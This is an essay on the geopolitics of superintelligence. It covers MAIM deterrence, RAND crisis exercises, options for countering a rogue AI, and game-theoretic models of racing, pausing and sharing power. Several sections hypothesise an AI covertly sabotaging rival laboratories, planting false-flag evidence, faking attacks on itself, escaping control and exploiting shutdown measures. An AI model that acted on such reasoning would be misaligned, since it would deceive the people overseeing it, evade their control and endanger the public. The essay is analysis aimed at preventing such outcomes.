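Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM already describes relations between the great powers, whether or not anyone has agreed to it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives some of the reasons. Frontier AI needs data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and spies and military hackers routinely prepare attacks on foreign technology. To make this situation more stable, the paper proposes that states tell one another what would provoke an attack, place data centres far from cities and develop ways to inspect each other's projects.

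Games offer a little evidence that governments might behave like this. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies racing to build powerful AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 of these games, held over four years, and concluded that such races are destabilising. In the games, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the frontrunner from deploying its AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). But players lose nothing by starting an imaginary war, so they may be more willing to attack than real leaders.

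### Objections and a reply

Deterrence requires each side to know roughly what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would watch chips and data centres and could miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of two American administrations. Spies could also raise a false alarm, for example if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service and the United States thought China was about to build a superintelligence. Since both sides know such mistakes are possible, a state that expects an attack has a reason to strike first.

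It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly warrants an attack. Governments now regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war.

An attack might also escalate. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could risk nuclear war by hacking an American laboratory. Better security might increase the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

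The last objection is that sabotage may not do enough harm to deter the victim. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that a state that stops voluntarily loses its programme just as a sabotaged state does, so it might as well carry on and hope to succeed.

Even a high chance of sabotage may not deter a state from racing. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to the state, and that stopping and being sabotaged are both worth nothing. If its rivals have a 90% chance of sabotaging it successfully, racing is still worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average, which is better than stopping. To deter the state, its rivals would have to make being sabotaged more than about 11 worse than stopping, or make stopping worth more than 10. They could make stopping worth more by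 agreeing to stop as well.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that these critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation. Under MAIM, a state attacks to stop a rival's project, as the United States did with Iran's nuclear programme. The state therefore doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

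They propose one clear threshold, a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without human involvement. They say that, by most forecasts, such a fleet would need months or years to produce a superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and act. They also think some vagueness is useful. The United States, for example, has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and its rivals seem reluctant to test the limit.

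Advocates of sabotage accept that it may delay a determined state rather than stop it, but they only hope to prevent a destabilising bid for superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something better. A project that has to protect itself also has less money for research. They argue that a race to superintelligence would create a risk of escalation whether or not anyone adopted their proposals.

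The reply is convincing about delay, since even six months could matter a great deal in a close race. It is less convincing about observation, because the proposed line concerns activity inside a data centre, where AIs doing research might look much like AIs serving customers. Anonymous sabotage also has a drawback, because a victim that doesn't know who attacked it may not know what it must do to avoid the next attack.

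Others at RAND would rely less on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

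### Threats against an AI that acts for itself

MAIM threatens governments, which can order a project to stop. The threat could work while people still control the AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a country's allies to worry that the country might lose control of its AI. Sabotage can also prevent a dangerous AI from being built, whether or not that AI would have feared sabotage.

Once an AI is acting for itself, its government may no longer be able to meet a demand to stop it. Any threat behind that demand would then have to deter the AI itself, which might survive the loss of a data centre.

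A threat also deters only if the target expects to be left alone when it complies. A government that found an AI secretly planning to attack other laboratories would probably want to shut it down no matter what it promised. The AI would then gain little by holding back, and might attack sooner. Deterrence is more likely to work on an AI that people already tolerate and that can achieve most of its goals without fighting.

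Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could help an AI trying to suppress its rivals. MAIM's supporters ask states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that other states see it as a drastic escalation, but an AI could exploit the weaknesses this leaves. And if states regularly sabotaged one another's projects without admitting it, an AI could do the same and each victim would suspect a foreign government. Making laboratories more resilient avoids this problem because it protects them against any attacker.

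### Four rehearsals of a crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how people with experience of government and policy reacted to an imaginary attack by AI. RAND ran the exercise, "Robot Insurgency", four times from spring 2025, with different participants each time. In each two-hour run, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president.

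In the first part, someone has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second part, a week later, investigators have established that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories, but their goals are unknown.

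Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the 12 people in the third run were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth had government experience.

In the first part, the participants' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
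| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Quickly lock down networks to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

Participants thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. They looked for measures that would be useful no matter who was responsible, and suggested strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure, isolating data centres the attacker might have entered and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

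Participants doubted that the government could do all this. In every run, they wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but didn't know which ones, or whether anyone could shut down so many at once. Private companies own most of the systems and employ most of the AI experts. When participants learned that the attacker was an AI, they wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be "nearly impossible".

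That judgement depends heavily on the script, in which the AI has already spread around the world before anyone identifies it. Officials who caught an AI while it was still in a few data centres would have easier options. The participants also had no information about the AI's motives, so the exercise doesn't show how they would treat one that attacked AI laboratories but not the water supply.

An exercise like this can show how officials reason, what they ask first and where they lack plans, but not how a real crisis would end. Nobody played the Chinese government or the AI, so neither could react to American decisions. Real officials would also have more than two hours, better intelligence and far more to lose.

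### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, examines what the United States could do if an AI had already spread worldwide and threatened human survival. Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, chose three measures that might have global reach and that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, but found none of them reliable.

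The most destructive response would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damaged electronics on the ground. Nobody can know in advance how much equipment would fail, because buildings provide some protection and some devices are more vulnerable than others. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering just a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. The explosions might also wreck the power grids that people needed to continue the fight, and other nuclear states could mistake them for the start of a nuclear war.

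Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. But the internet has no central off switch, and its operators are spread across many countries. A capable AI might also find connections that people had overlooked. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it without the internet, while hospitals, banks and transport struggled to function.

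The third possibility is to use other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would multiply and use up the computing power it needed, while others would hunt for and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is more promising than the other two, but very speculative. A program that people controlled tightly might be too weak to win, and one with more freedom might itself escape control. Defenders could at least use whole data centres, whereas a rogue AI would have to steal computing power. This advantage would be smaller against the leading developer's AI, which might start with data centres of its own.

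Vermeer concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention is especially important because they have no dependable remedy. But the study considers an especially difficult case, since it assumes an AI that can survive without people to maintain its machines and leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. An AI trying to stay ahead of all its rivals would probably need a lot of computing power in places that governments can find. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would have to operate within the limits of computation and physics.

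Some of these measures would also help the AI suppress its rivals. An electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown would interrupt AI research everywhere, including at the laboratories that the AI wanted to stop. An AI that had prepared for the interruption might end up further ahead. On a smaller scale, it could plant signs of infection in a rival's data centre so that the government would isolate the centre.

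### Blame and alliances

An AI that attacked secretly would benefit from the kind of confusion seen in RAND's exercise. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. Suppose investigators think China and a rogue AI are equally likely to be behind an attack, and then find code in a Chinese style. If such code would appear in 80% of Chinese attacks but only 5% of attacks by an AI, the chance that China is responsible rises to 94%. If the AI would plant such code in 80% of its attacks too, the chance stays at 50%.

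A false report from an AI may already have nearly caused a clash. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese article, retells a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East in spring 2026. The chatbot reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst realised that the report was baseless. The error was accidental, but an AI that wanted the United States and China to fight could produce more convincing evidence.

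In all four runs of RAND's exercise, participants wanted a private channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up for incidents involving what the American government calls "super intelligence", and to hold regular talks. The Chinese account of the meeting also affirmed that people must keep AI under their control. But Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the agreement includes no way to verify or enforce it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements in mid-November still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. A government that received a warning might also suspect a trick.

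The campaign would become harder to hide as it grew. One failed training run would look like bad luck, and two or three might look like the work of a foreign government. But to stop all rival development, the AI would have to disable laboratories in the United States, China and elsewhere, and governments could then compare what had happened. The only leading project still running normally would be an obvious suspect. The AI could fake an attack on itself, but it would have to keep up the pretence while it used its lead.

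Open attacks on many countries' laboratories would give those countries a strong reason to share evidence and act together. They could search for the computers running the AI, cut off their power and refuse to supply the AI with chips. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so the American government's choice would matter most. If the AI had escaped from an American company, the United States would have as much reason as China to shut it down. If the American government were using the AI, or other governments believed that it was, those governments might unite against the United States instead, and the crisis would become a confrontation between nuclear powers.

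Even governments that agreed on the culprit might hesitate to cooperate fully. To compare evidence, they would have to reveal how their own secret AI projects worked, and each might hope to capture the attacking AI rather than destroy it. They would also want more AI of their own. In every run of RAND's exercise, some participants argued that only AI could defend against such attacks, and asked for plans to keep developing it during the crisis. If an AI attacked its rivals but failed to disable them all, several governments could therefore end up building stronger AI than before, under military protection.

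## What follows for a world with several powerful AIs

A government that expects a rival's AI to become able to stop all other AI development has reason to race the rival, attack it or seek a deal. This is true even if the rival doesn't plan to use its AI that way, or if no AI could do it. Such expectations can therefore cause wars or treaties before anyone has tried to stop other AI development.

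Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. They are less sure that fear of superintelligence would lead to a deliberate preventive war, both because of the doubts that critics of MAIM raise and because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government that saw an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's laboratories might do the same.

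### Why a power that expects to weaken may attack

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational states should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why they sometimes fail.

One problem is secrecy, which can keep rivals from agreeing on who is stronger. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but it could not prove its strength without giving away its plans. A country with a secret AI model would have the same difficulty.

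The other is the *commitment problem*. A state that is growing stronger may promise to be moderate later, but nobody can make it keep the promise, so a state that expects to weaken may prefer to fight now.

Suppose a leader and a rival are dividing a prize worth 1, and only the division after the balance of power shifts counts. The leader has a 0.7 chance of winning a war now but only a 0.4 chance later, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Fighting now gives the leader 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 on average. If the leader waits, the rival will have a 0.6 chance of winning and will accept no less than 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. That leaves at most 0.5 for the leader, so it does better by fighting now.

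The war is still wasteful, because both sides would prefer a permanent split of 0.7 to 0.3. The rival, for example, expects only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting today. It would promise to keep to the 0.7 to 0.3 split, but once it had grown stronger it could demand at least 0.5. The weakening state fights because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept".

More generally, the leader attacks if

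fall in its chance of winning > its cost of war + the rival's cost of war.

In the example, 0.3 is more than 0.2. If the leader's chance fell only to 0.55, the rival would settle for as little as 0.35. The leader could then get up to 0.65 by waiting, so peace would be possible again. But the leader would also have to expect reasonable terms, because a rival that bargained as hard as possible would leave it only 0.45.

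The speed of the shift in power matters as well as its size. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than the *surplus*, which is what is left after each side gets what it could secure by fighting. If the shift is slow, the rising side can compensate the other along the way. Suppose the time before the shift accounts for at least a fifth of the prize's total value, and war does each side damage worth a tenth of whatever is at stake. The rising rival could then keep the peace by letting the leader have everything until the shift. A very fast takeoff might leave too little time for such compensation.

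An AI that could disable its rivals with little loss to its own side would make attacks more likely. If each side lost only 0.01 from sabotage, a fall of more than 0.02 would be enough to justify it. But if nuclear retaliation raised each side's loss from war to 0.5 or more, no fall could be large enough. Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures.

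In a close AI race, each side might expect its position to weaken. The leader may fear losing its lead, while the follower may fear that the lead will become permanent. Either might attack out of fear, even though at most one of them can be right.

An advantage to striking first makes peace even harder to maintain. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust the other, and the prospect of future dealings doesn't help because the loser may be dead. Fearon doubts that this has caused many wars by itself, since the leaders of 1914, for example, had already lived at peace with the same weapons. Past peace is less reassuring when the weapons are hacking tools that improve every few months.

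### Making promises that last

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage. After that, other countries could not punish it for breaking its promises. They might be happy for it to have superintelligence if it could guarantee to share the benefits and leave them alone, but they have no reason to rely on its goodwill.

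The essay suggests two remedies. Better lie detectors might show whether leaders meant to keep a treaty, although leaders can change their minds or lose office. A country could also build an AI that refused to help it dominate others, but foreign inspectors would have to keep checking that the country hadn't retrained or replaced it.

Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to give away some sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. A leader in AI could similarly give its rivals chips or copies of its model. This would be more dependable than a promise, because the rivals could defend themselves if the leader broke the agreement, but it would also give more actors access to a dangerous technology.

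### When a pause is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game between a frontrunner and a laggard to model whether self-interested states would agree to stop before anyone built a superintelligence. Each state can race or pause. Racing is faster, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% risk of losing control of its AI, which would be a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses removes this risk.

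Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Each state loses C in the catastrophe. W would be close to 1 if the winner could suppress every rival, and lower if the loser could carry on and catch up.

The game has four possible "worlds". The table shows which values of C produce each one when W is 1 and the states are fairly certain what building a superintelligence will take. The figures come from putting values into Roussel and colleagues' formulas. The last column assumes a frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

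| World | What the states do | C if evenly matched | C with a clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause if each trusts the other; otherwise both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Evenly matched states race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. As the harm they expect from losing control rises, pausing becomes possible and eventually the best choice whatever the other state does. A clear frontrunner is more willing to pause because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard may see the pause as its only chance to overtake.

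If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states can agree to pause once C reaches 0.8. A belief that no winner could suppress its rivals would therefore make such an agreement easier. Greater uncertainty about what it will take to build a superintelligence has a similar effect, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes, but accept that there still seems to be limited political room for a moratorium. This evidence is fairly weak, since a government can fund a safety institute while racing to develop AI.

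The thresholds also depend on the assumed 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of experts. At 5%, evenly matched states would agree to pause only if C were above 2.9. In the model, a pause also removes all the risk and one state still wins afterwards, so the model describes a slower, safer race better than a permanent ban. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a pause less likely.

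### The case that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: that the first superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They argue that China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their survival. Those countries might steal its results, which would erase the American lead, or attack if its security was too good for that.

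There are ways to avoid this dilemma, but none helps the case for racing. Rivals who didn't understand the stakes might leave the project alone, but then the United States would have no need to race them. The United States could try to hide the project, but the huge data centres it would need are hard to conceal. Rivals might hold back if they thought they could win, but the race would then be too close for anyone to spend much time on safety.

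Even without a war, the winner could lose control of its AI. An AI able to defeat every army would be exceptionally dangerous if it escaped, and the rapid progress needed for such a lead would leave little time to develop ways to control it. If the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose that a state thinks the other will hold back with probability q. It should hold back too if

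10q > 2q + 1 × (1 − q),

which is true whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still be good enough.

That result depends heavily on the numbers. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, the game named in the title of Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Nobody has measured these payoffs. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* includes sliders that let readers enter their own estimates, such as the probability of doom. Root (2026) found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

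Racing alone is worth more if the winner could suppress everyone else while keeping control of its AI. A government confident of both would have a strong reason to race. Katzke and Futerman make a good case against that confidence, but they treat each state as a single rational actor that mainly wants to survive. A company or an ambitious leader may value winning much more.

### If suppression is impossible, partly possible or easy

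If no AI can suppress its rivals, several powerful AIs will probably coexist. One may be much richer than the others, as in some runs of Sytsma's growth model, but the weaker ones can combine against it. For example, an AI with 40% of the world's power might defeat any one of three rivals with 20% each, but it would have good reason to avoid a war with all three. Such a balance could last a long time, but it might not be peaceful, because the commitment problem would return whenever one power grew much faster than another.

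If the leaders can stop weak projects but not one another, they might form a cartel, leaving one another alone and working together to keep newcomers out. The nearest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which five states kept their nuclear weapons and nearly all the others promised not to build any. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left it.

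A cartel of the United States and China could deny chips to most newcomers. It would be more stable than a worldwide ban in one respect, since its members would not have to give up their own AI. But newcomers would need less computing power every year as algorithms improved. Each member would also suspect the other of trying to pull ahead, and both would have the means to do so. If one gained a large enough lead, it could end up ruling alone.

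If suppression is easy, the first AI able to do it can rule alone. The period before that would be especially dangerous, because everyone who understood the situation would have a strong reason to win the race or stop the leader. Threats of sabotage such as MAIM might then delay such an AI, but states would face great pressure to carry them out.

Nobody knows in advance which of these conditions will hold. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep its long-term options open, instead of trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

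### Sharing power by agreement

A singleton can also form without conquest. Bostrom suggests that all advanced cultures might come to accept the same values and in effect act as one. Alternatively, a moral code might spread because its followers treated one another better than outsiders. Once enough had adopted the code and could check who complied, others would gain by joining.

States could also set up an enforcer by treaty, perhaps an AI with authority only to stop attacks and punish broken agreements. This would solve the commitment problem directly. In the earlier example, the leader could accept 0.7, knowing it would keep that amount. But the enforcer would have to be stronger than any of the states, and they would all have to trust it before they gave it that power.

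*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a less centralised bargain. The United States and China could agree in advance that whichever won the race would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything would instead be guaranteed 20% of power and resources. Its expected share is the same, but most people would much prefer the guarantee to an 80% chance of getting nothing.

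Suppose a country's satisfaction is the square root of its share. The guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth only 0.2. The country would accept any guaranteed share above 4%, since √0.04 = 0.2. A favourite with an 80% chance would accept anything above 64%. Both would therefore prefer many possible divisions to the race, even before counting the damage a race might do.

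These figures depend on the assumption that the AIs dislike risk. An AI that was indifferent to risk would value a guaranteed 80% of the prize the same as an 80% chance of getting all of it. It would still have reason to share if a conflict would destroy part of the prize, but it would demand a larger share than a risk-averse AI would.

The bargain has to come early, because a country that has already won has no reason to share. It also has to bind the winner, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes as very difficult. AI might help by monitoring compliance without revealing other secrets. Until such methods exist, a country would be safer if it also kept some power of its own, such as a nuclear deterrent or a large stock of chips.

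### One power or many

The case for a single power is that some problems are very hard to solve without one. Bostrom lists arms races and a scramble to colonise space that would use up resources everyone might have shared. Competition could also push a civilisation in a direction nobody wanted. Rendall and colleagues argue that AIs that put less effort into gaining power are likely to lose influence to those that put in more, so even AIs that obeyed their makers could together cause a catastrophe. A single power whose position was secure would not face this pressure.

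The case for several powers is that any one of them may turn out badly. If a state adopts a ruinous policy today, its people can emigrate, its competitors can overtake it, and reformers can point to a more successful neighbour. Bostrom notes that these protections would be missing under a bad singleton, although a good one might preserve a variety of societies. With several powers, people also have more than one chance to build an AI that behaves well.

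Having several powerful AIs works less well if any one of them could destroy everyone. If ten AIs each have an independent 1% chance per decade of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10% per decade. A single ruling AI with the same 1% risk would be much safer from decade to decade, but it might have bad aims from the start. If the chance of that is 20%, and permanent bad rule is as bad as the catastrophe, ten AIs are safer over periods of up to about 25 years, and a single ruler is safer over longer ones. If better defences cut each AI's risk, including the single ruler's, to 0.1% per decade, that threshold would rise to about 250 years.
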